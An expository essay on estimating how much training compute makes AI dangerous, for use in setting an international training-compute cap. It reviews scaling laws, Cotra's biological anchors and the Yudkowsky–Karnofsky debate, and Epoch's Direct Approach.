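# Estimating how much training compute makes AI dangerous: building the probability distribution and using it to set a cap

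## What is being estimated, and in what units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Developers have increased it about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Models have generally become more capable as training compute has grown, so several proposals for an international agreement on AI would impose a training-compute cap, which prohibits training runs above a fixed number of operations. Choosing that number requires an estimate of how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Nobody knows the amount, so the estimate has to be a probability distribution.

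Governments must set a cap before a model exists, but testers can find out what a model can do only after somebody has trained it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit capabilities directly. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI settles for limiting compute because a test might reveal the danger too late. Once a model has been trained, it is hard to withdraw. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialized chips on which AI runs) to train but only a few to run, and that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

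### Danger-onset compute and its four conditions

Danger-onset compute is the least training compute a model needs to cross the danger bar with the algorithms, data and post-training methods available on a stated date. The danger bar is the stated level of a capability at which a model counts as dangerous for the estimate. A figure for danger-onset compute is meaningful only if its author specifies the bar, the date, the effort allowed after the main training run, and who trains the model.

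Developers who worry about the same hazard set the bar for danger in different places, and each bar has its own onset. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. One way to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the extra harm expected, so a model can pass OpenAI's High level without triggering it. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. Barnett's bar is lower than most, since he also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful one, or if somebody could modify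 it into one.

The date matters because better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett collects. A figure that is right for the methods of 2026 will be too high for those of 2028. MIRI imagines a gap of one to two years before its agreement takes effect, and calls its cap a gamble on what algorithms and data can do at that point.

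A model can also become more capable after the main training run. Developers add enhancements such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tools, and users can apply more inference compute by letting the model reason longer or try more often. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute, from studies that predate the reasoning models of late 2024. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that evaluators should report capability as a function of inference compute, because a single score depends on how much the tester allowed. For the same reason, an onset estimate needs to state the inference compute it assumes.

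Trainers vary greatly in skill. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and found that scores differed widely at similar compute. They therefore fitted a curve at the score that 98% of models do not exceed. At 10^24 operations, the curve gives an attainable score of 0.54 on the hardest tier of a mathematics test. Danger-onset compute is defined as the "least" amount because a cap has to hold against the best developer who trains beneath it, so the scores near this curve are the relevant ones. Under MIRI's draft, monitored developers could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so a covert project with newer ones would have a lower onset than a lawful project.

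### FLOP, orders of magnitude and quantiles

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips a year.

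There is less agreement on which operations to count than on the unit. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run ("pre-training"), because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. That figure dates from 2024 and may not hold for models that have since gone through heavy reinforcement learning. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The essay site Keep the Future Human goes further and adds a larger model's training compute to the total for a model distilled from it (trained on its output). An estimate and a cap must count the same operations for the comparison between them to be valid.

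An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10^27 is two orders above 10^25. Analysts are uncertain by factors of ten or more about how much training compute makes AI dangerous, so they plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each order has the same width. On this scale, 10^25 is halfway between 10^24 and 10^26.

The cumulative probability at a given compute level is the chance that danger begins at or below that level. The 10% quantile is the compute level at which the cumulative probability is 10%, and the median is the 50% quantile. The following table illustrates these terms with invented numbers, based on the algorithms of 2026 and a bell curve over the exponent.

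| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins at or below this level |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3% |
| 10^25 | 10% |
| 10^26 | 26% |
| 10^27 | 50% |
| 10^28 | 74% |
| 10^29 | 90% |

Each row of the table gives the risk for the cap in its left column. A cap of 10^26 FLOP leaves a 26% chance that a permitted run could cross the danger bar, without accounting for whether anybody would carry out that run. Lowering the chance to 10% requires a cap of 10^25, two orders of magnitude below the median. The ordinary average is no use here because a few enormous values dominate it. In this example it is about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, above the 90% quantile.

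### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, called its loss, to its size, data and training compute. A common form is L = E + k·C^(−α), where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are fitted to real training runs. The exponent α is small. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving the remaining error takes about a million times the compute, which corresponds to an α of 0.05. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the exponent from separate ones for model size and data, α = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D), assuming the developer divides compute optimally between the two. Reinforcement learning appears to follow a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems solved as an S-curve that flattens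 at high compute. MIRI stresses that all such formulas hold algorithms and data quality fixed, although both change across the field as a whole.

Effective compute, which is meant to fix this, is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Suppose the methods of 2026 need a tenth of the compute that those of 2024 needed for the same result. A 2026 run of 10^25 FLOP then amounts to 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms. An analyst can keep one distribution in reference-year units and shift it down the scale of physical compute as methods improve. If the invented curve above shifts down by one order of magnitude, the risk left by the same cap of 10^26 FLOP rises from 26% to 50%. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which performance measure should define "the same result", or on when in a model's life to measure it,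 and they advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

### Three targets that sources conflate

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human beings, but the term has more than one meaning. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes AI that is better than nearly everyone from AI that is better than all of civilization. Specific dangerous capabilities are narrower. The main developers track three: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

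Most published compute distributions are for TAI, but a cap usually has another purpose. An AI able to transform the whole economy could presumably also run cyber operations or do AI research, but an AI that can do one of those things can't necessarily transform the economy. Using a TAI distribution to estimate when AI becomes dangerous is therefore likely to place the onset too high. Barnett's wider definition weakens the case that a TAI distribution would place the onset too low when the danger is superintelligence. If a model that automates AI research can produce a superintelligent successor, a government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to estimate the onset of automated research.

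The strength of the evidence also varies by capability. Anterola and colleagues built a model of expected cyber harm, though they chose many of its parameters themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little public evidence to support any number. For automated research, they gave up on modeling harm and proposed watching for a break in the rate of AI progress.

### Compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute largely on practical grounds. A developer can calculate it from the design of a run before the run begins, and data-center owners can help to verify it without seeing the model. With given algorithms, a developer can't reduce compute without losing capability, but can train a model to do badly on a test. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so rules based on compute fall mainly on the richest developers.

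Compute is connected to danger only indirectly, because it correlates with loss, loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

A gradual fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in measured capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* attributes such jumps to the way tasks are scored. If a task has r steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^r. For a task of 20 steps, gradually raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from 12% to 82%. This explains the jump, but the jump can still be harmful,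 because a real attack also fails if any one phase fails. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack in the same way, as the product of the chances of success at each phase.

The relation between compute and capability has been more stable over time on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves on older models and tested them on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. Automated AI research looks more like mathematics than like a test of knowledge, which would be a reason to expect the compute it requires to fall faster, though nobody has shown this.

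A newer worry is that spending will shift from training models to running them, which Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warned could undermine rules based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for this effect in benchmark data. Models with more training compute still scored higher at every inference budget, and extra inference brought diminishing returns in every period. He estimates that it takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. The two token counts behind his main example, 1.6 million and 111,300, give a figure closer to 1.2. Training compute has therefore held up as a proxy so far, though imperfectly.

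Some critics reject training compute as a measure of danger altogether. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that some harmful campaigns need so little compute that any threshold low enough to stop them would also disrupt ordinary business and academic work. A training-compute cap cannot do much about these harms, so an estimate used to set one should exclude them from what it counts as dangerous.

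Many who defend compute thresholds want them only as a first filter, including Heim and Koessler and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against using training compute alone. Closer testing can correct a filter that stops too much or too little. It can't do the same for a cap, because a prohibited run produces no model to test, and a dangerous model below the cap can be tested only after the training that the cap was meant to prevent. MIRI accepts compute as a crude proxy because it sees nothing better that works in advance. That seems right for a prohibition, but the distribution then has to be wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in every link between compute and danger.

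*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the strict caps in four proposed agreements, mostly written in 2025. They range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times that much compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $700 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. On the invented curve above, the lowest cap leaves a 3% risk and the highest leaves 50%.

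## Estimates anchored to the human brain and to evolution

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so some researchers start from it when they estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI of similar ability. They call such an estimate a biological anchor. The most detailed set is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model if researchers used the algorithms of 2020 and had two to five years to work out the design.

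Her target was transformative AI, not a danger threshold, but her model has separate inputs, so an analyst can substitute a different target and see which inputs change.

### The formula and its inputs

Cotra weighed six hypotheses about which biological quantity is the best guide. Four of them share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. According to the research institute Epoch AI's guide to the report, a language model processes three or four words of text in that time. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time needed to determine during training whether a small change made the model better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. K × P^α is the number of samples the model has to learn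 from, each one horizon long. The formula therefore multiplies the number of samples by the length of each in subjective seconds and by the number of operations per subjective second.

The starting point for F is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, this amounts to roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Cotra set F ten times higher, at 10^16 FLOP/s, mainly because she expected human designs to be less efficient than the brain.

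She then derived P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speech, reading and reaction times. Her central estimate is about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which makes P about 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in the human brain. Because P rises with F, an error of one order of magnitude in F changes the estimate of training compute by about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

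The exponent α is about 0.8, so the data requirement grows a little more slowly than model size. She sets K to 1,700 in a worked example about learning video games. With these values, a brain-scale model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that comes to 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon length.

### Horizon length

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and found every value from one second to several years plausible. She split this range into three hypotheses of equal width on a logarithmic scale. The fourth column below shows the product of the central inputs. The last column shows her own medians, which are somewhat lower because she combined whole distributions.

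| Hypothesis | Range of H | Central H | Product of central inputs (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Published median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Every row uses the same assumptions about F, K, P and α. Her medians span seven orders of magnitude, and the central horizon grows by six orders of magnitude, so nearly all of the difference between the hypotheses comes from H.

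Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly models learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals need a few years. She argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person, so its training would have to select for the ability to learn. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, and training might need equally long trials.

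She also listed ways around this. A human judge can reward a good step without waiting for the final outcome. Researchers can break long reasoning into short pieces and train a model on each one. Skills learned over minutes may carry over to tasks that last days. For example, OpenAI's program for the game DOTA became strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

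In a simple model of hers, a share q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to those with the next shortest, and so on, with horizons ranging from one second to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement about 150,000-fold.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

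The lifetime anchor replaces the formula with the total computation a brain performs over about 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, to 10^27, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text. Another reason is that babies may start with knowledge built in by evolution.

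The genome anchor keeps F and a horizon of years but sets P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, which gives a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. It is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, not through the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact. She also calculated that, if the idea were right, a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had trained one.

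For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any moment and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode worm. That gives 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

Critics have argued that this total is too low or too high, and Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected their corrections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The total leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment for the animals, which a rerun of evolution would require. Nuño Sempere estimated this at between 5 × 10^27 FLOP and at least 4 × 10^29, which is negligible beside 10^41, but simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60. Ege Erdil based his estimate on the solar energy that reaches the Earth and got 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt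 redid his calculation with the energy efficiency of a human body, which is far below the physical limit he had used, and got 2 × 10^40. Marius Hobbhahn kept the total but cut the anchor's weight to 3%, because evolution is an inefficient way to search.

These corrections matter little for a cap. A government is very unlikely to set one near 10^40 FLOP, and the chance that AI becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP hardly depends on whether evolution took 10^40 or 10^45.

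### The weights

Cotra gave each hypothesis a probability of correctly estimating the minimum compute needed. She thought it 90% likely that the amount estimated by the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and 80% likely that the amount estimated by the long-horizon hypothesis, or less, would be. She then divided the 80% among the hypotheses it covered, according to how plausible she found each one.

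| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these (more compute needed) | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median rises from 10^27 to 10^28 here because she removed probability from compute levels that companies could already afford. The first three rows hold 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon row brings the total to 65%, so the median of the mixture lies near 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. She described the weights as rough and dependent on intuition. She could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one third, which would push much of the distribution above 10^38.

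### The 2022 revision and later models

Combined with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, the distribution gave a median date for TAI of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved the median to 2040. One reason was that she now used a lower and more specific bar, AI that could speed up AI research itself. This is close to a danger bar for automated AI research. Another reason was that training for the ability to learn might be unnecessary, which made short horizons more plausible.

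Later economic models assume similar compute requirements. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) assumes that training AI to do all human cognitive work would take about 10^36 FLOP with early-2020s algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do a fifth of that work would need about 10,000 times less. GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of automation and growth, sets the requirement for full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

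The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the 2020 report influenced Davidson's model, so pooling the figures as independent estimates would count much of the same reasoning more than once. Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude is a guess, but it addresses the question that matters for a cap, which is how much sooner AI reaches part of human ability than all of it.

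### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that a quantity measured in a living thing does not constrain a machine that works differently. For example, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, which does not imply that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected new methods to replace those of 2020, which would make a requirement calculated for 2020 methods irrelevant.

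Yudkowsky reluctantly made one biological argument, which the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI from the brain's computing power but ignored the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the right figure for training lies somewhere between that of evolution, which finds solutions by chance, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from experience. The range runs from 10^24 FLOP for childhood to 10^41 FLOP for evolution. At 17 orders of magnitude, it hardly narrows the estimate, but he expects new methods to move the requirement toward the lower end.

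Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still defended the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats its output as a limit on how long TAI is likely to take. On this view, if a brute-force method would work at some level of compute, a cleverer one should need no more, so the limit doesn't depend on engineers actually copying the brain or rerunning evolution.

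There is also some evidence that biological quantities can help estimate those of machines. Cotra cites a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano between human technologies and their natural counterparts. The technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. The gap between a machine and its natural counterpart can therefore be large but fairly regular, although nobody knows whether this pattern holds for learning.

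Karnofsky's reply works better for forecasting dates than for setting a cap. To set a cap, a government needs to know which caps are low enough, but an upper bound on the compute requirement shows only which are certainly too high. Yudkowsky's objection is most damaging to this use of the anchors, because a better method could bring the requirement far below all of them. The anchors can support the middle and upper parts of a distribution, but the lower tail needs other evidence.

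### A check against the models of 2026

By 2026 the largest training runs had used roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. To compare them with a distribution for 2020 algorithms, an analyst has to multiply by six years of algorithmic progress. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, contrasts the assumption in the 2020 report, about 30% a year, with Epoch's later figure of about 200%, which means a tripling every year. At 30% a year, the 2026 runs amount to about 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At 200%, they amount to 7 × 10^28 to 7 × 10^29. (Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, also differed from Cotra on algorithmic efficiency, hardware costs and spending, as Hadshar reports.)

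At the slower rate, the runs fall below every median in the table of weights. At the faster rate, they pass the lifetime median but remain at least one order of magnitude below the short-horizon median. By 2026, AI had not transformed the world economy in Cotra's sense of raising annual growth from about 3% to about 30%. This is mild evidence against the lifetime anchor and barely changes the rest of the distribution.

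Running the formula backward gives a sharper test. With K and α unchanged, we can solve for the model size F allowed by 7 × 10^29 FLOP, the largest 2026 run at the faster rate. With a horizon of one year, F is about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, a fifth of what Cotra estimated for a mouse brain. With a horizon of 32 seconds, F is 4 × 10^14, a little under half the figure for a human brain. With a horizon of one second, it is 3 × 10^15, about three times the human figure.

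Models of 2026 write working software and carry out long programming tasks. These abilities are hard to reconcile with a fifth of a mouse brain, even though comparisons between models and animals are loose. Either the horizon for such skills is far shorter than a year, or the formula overstates the data they require. Both possibilities lower the estimate for capabilities that depend on programming, including cyberattacks and much of AI research. This is weaker evidence about skills for which feedback arrives slowly, such as running a laboratory.

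The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett collected, the largest 2026 run would be equivalent to nearly 5 × 10^37 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above the median of the whole mixture. Either that rate has not held for six years, or the anchors are too low for TAI.

### From a transformative task to a dangerous one

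To adapt the model, an analyst replaces the transformative task with a stated danger bar and goes through the inputs again.

The horizon, H, is usually shorter for dangerous capabilities. Software gives quick feedback, since an exploit either works or fails, and Cotra named security among the fields where work comes in separate episodes of hours or days. Help with biological weapons depends partly on knowledge that a model can learn by predicting text, which has a very short horizon. The horizon for automated AI research is harder to estimate because a single experiment may take minutes or weeks, and a danger threshold that requires original research programs would restore some of the argument for a long horizon. Each tenfold increase in H raises the compute estimate tenfold.

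The required model size probably falls too, because the brain controls a body, reads faces and does many other things that a cyberattack does not require. With P tied to F, a model one order of magnitude smaller cuts the compute estimate by 1.8 orders. The required size can also rise. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires more than most human experts can do, and a threshold set at superintelligence might require a larger model than Cotra assumed.

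The table below shows three worked cases. The inputs in the second and third rows are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes that the compute requirement has fallen to a third of its previous value each year since 2020.

| Task | F | P | H | FLOP, 2020 algorithms | FLOP, 2026 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative, medium horizon | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
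| Dangerous, model one order smaller | 10^15 | 3 × 10^13 | 17 minutes | 10^32 | 10^29 |
| Dangerous, model two orders smaller | 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | 32 seconds | 5 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^25 |

The two dangerous cases differ by more than three orders of magnitude, and nothing in biology shows which is right. The lower one is within the range of proposed caps, 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the higher one is well above it.

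The weights also shift, because under the long-horizon, genome and evolution hypotheses the model needs some ability that evolution took many generations to produce, and a narrow dangerous task may not require it. If an analyst gives the lifetime anchor 15%, short horizons 45%, the genome anchor 5%, medium horizons 25% and everything else 10% (again, invented numbers), the middle of the distribution drops by about three orders of magnitude. An analyst who changes the weights this way should not also shorten the horizon within each hypothesis, because that would count the same change twice.

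One of Cotra's arguments against low compute estimates applies poorly to dangerous capabilities. She reasoned that if a few more orders of magnitude of compute could produce a transformative model, companies would already have paid for it. Companies have no such commercial incentive to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, and a model trained for another purpose may have that ability before anybody tests for it.

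The rest is largely guesswork. Nobody has measured the effective horizon of a cyberattack or a research project, and K and α come from tasks that may not resemble either. Model size is just as uncertain. Human hackers and biologists show that a brain running at about 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for their work, but not how much smaller a specialized system could be.

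## Estimates from scaling laws and human imitation

Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from the measured errors of real language models instead of quantities in nature. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, reasoned that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be about as competent as the professional. A scaling law then gives the compute at which a model's text becomes that hard to recognize. (Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch, is not the MIRI researcher Barnett cited earlier.)

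Their target was transformative AI, which they expected to come from models that can do science. They criticized Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude and for making no intermediate predictions that anyone could check. They argued that their own method rests on quantities that experiments could measure.

### From prediction error to training compute

The calculation begins with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models, and then used to design a model called Chinchilla:

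L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is again the irreducible error, which reflects the unpredictability of human writing. The rest, L − E, is the excess error.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so every compute budget C has a best split between size and data. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works out the excess error as:

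L − E ≈ 1,070 × C^(−0.154)

At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Liu's figure for GPT-4's training compute, the excess error is 0.14 nats per token. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

The excess error, L − E, determines roughly how many tokens an ideal judge needs to tell the model's text from a human's. For each token, the judge knows how likely a human and the model each were to write it, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. On average, each token moves the natural logarithm of the odds toward the right answer by roughly the excess error. A judge who starts from even odds and wants 90% confidence has to reach odds of 9 to 1, which have a logarithm of 2.2. The judge settles on the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average movement toward the right answer is 1.76. The judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens on average, or 13 for GPT-4.

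Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges update in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant factor s, so they need s times as many tokens. If s is 53, GPT-4 would go undetected for about 670 tokens.

Finally, the analyst chooses k, the number of tokens over which the model has to pass for a human expert. Setting k equal to 1.76 × s/(L − E) and solving for compute gives:

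C ≈ (1,070 × k / (1.76 × s))^6.5

Epoch AI polled its own staff for both inputs. It used an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k, taking the typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a reference point. It used a median of 53 for the slowdown, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290, and called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective number in the model. With a slowdown of 53 and a k of 21,000, the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 10^35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

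### Why the range is so wide

Most of the width comes from the exponent of 6.5. Excess error falls only as compute to the power 0.154, so cutting it to a tenth, and thereby making k ten times as long, takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

Epoch's interval for k covers a factor of 111, which translates to 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The range from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the slowdown, taken separately, corresponds to nearly 10 orders. If the two inputs are independent, the result has a standard deviation of about seven orders and an 80% interval from roughly 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP, which is hardly narrower than the distribution Barnett and Besiroglu criticized. Epoch was also unsure of the exponents α and β, and gave each a standard deviation of 0.05. An error of 0.05 in either exponent moves the central estimate by two to four orders.

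Small disagreements about the inputs therefore make a large difference to the cap. If two analysts put the slowdown at 10 and 50, their compute estimates will differ by 4.5 orders of magnitude, while the caps proposed so far differ by only three. In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, tried several values of k and the slowdown. The group found none of them wildly implausible, yet they led to completely different forecasts.

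### The refitted scaling law

Two years after DeepMind published the formula, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that its numbers were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. DeepMind's paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13%. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

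The new fit has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Excess error then falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.178, so making k ten times longer requires 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 6.5. The table shows the same calculation with a slowdown of 53.

| Required length, k | FLOP, original fit (2023 algorithms) | FLOP, new fit (2023 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens (low end of Epoch's interval) | 10^28.4 | 10^26.7 |
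| 5,600 tokens (typical paper) | 10^31.3 | 10^29.2 |
| 21,000 tokens (middle) | 10^35.1 | 10^32.5 |
| 222,000 tokens (high end) | 10^41.7 | 10^38.2 |

Correcting the fit lowers the central estimate by about 2.6 orders of magnitude. Convergence Analysis reran a version of Epoch's code with the new numbers and got earlier dates for transformative AI. The dates were much earlier when the rerun included five outlying runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had left out.

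*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms part of the Chinchilla result, the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. But the Direct Approach relies on the absolute excess error at compute levels that nobody has reached, which is harder to estimate. DeepMind's fit used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the lower central estimate is about ten orders of magnitude above that. In one of the tests in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error on the farthest extrapolation was about four times its error inside the fitted range, and a newer formula did better.

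### How slow human judges are

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. Researchers would then compare the volunteers with the ideal judge. Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment.

Liu thinks the experiment would be hard to carry out as described. To score the ideal judge, researchers need the probability that a human would write a given phrase, including phrases that never occur in their sample of human text. Liu suggests asking volunteers to tell two language models apart instead, because researchers can calculate the probability that each model would write a given phrase.

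*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) describes the nearest published experiment, a game in which university students read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a language model had taken over from the human author. Most of the machine-written text came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Players picked the exact sentence 23% of the time, against 10% by chance. This doesn't give a slowdown, since that requires a comparison with an ideal judge. But a single constant slowdown fits the results badly, because skill varied widely between players, and a group that received a detailed guide and course credit for high scores improved with practice while the control group did not.

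*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) raised a related objection. Judges who know they update too slowly can correct for it. People also misread evidence and update in the wrong direction, which the slowdown factor leaves out.

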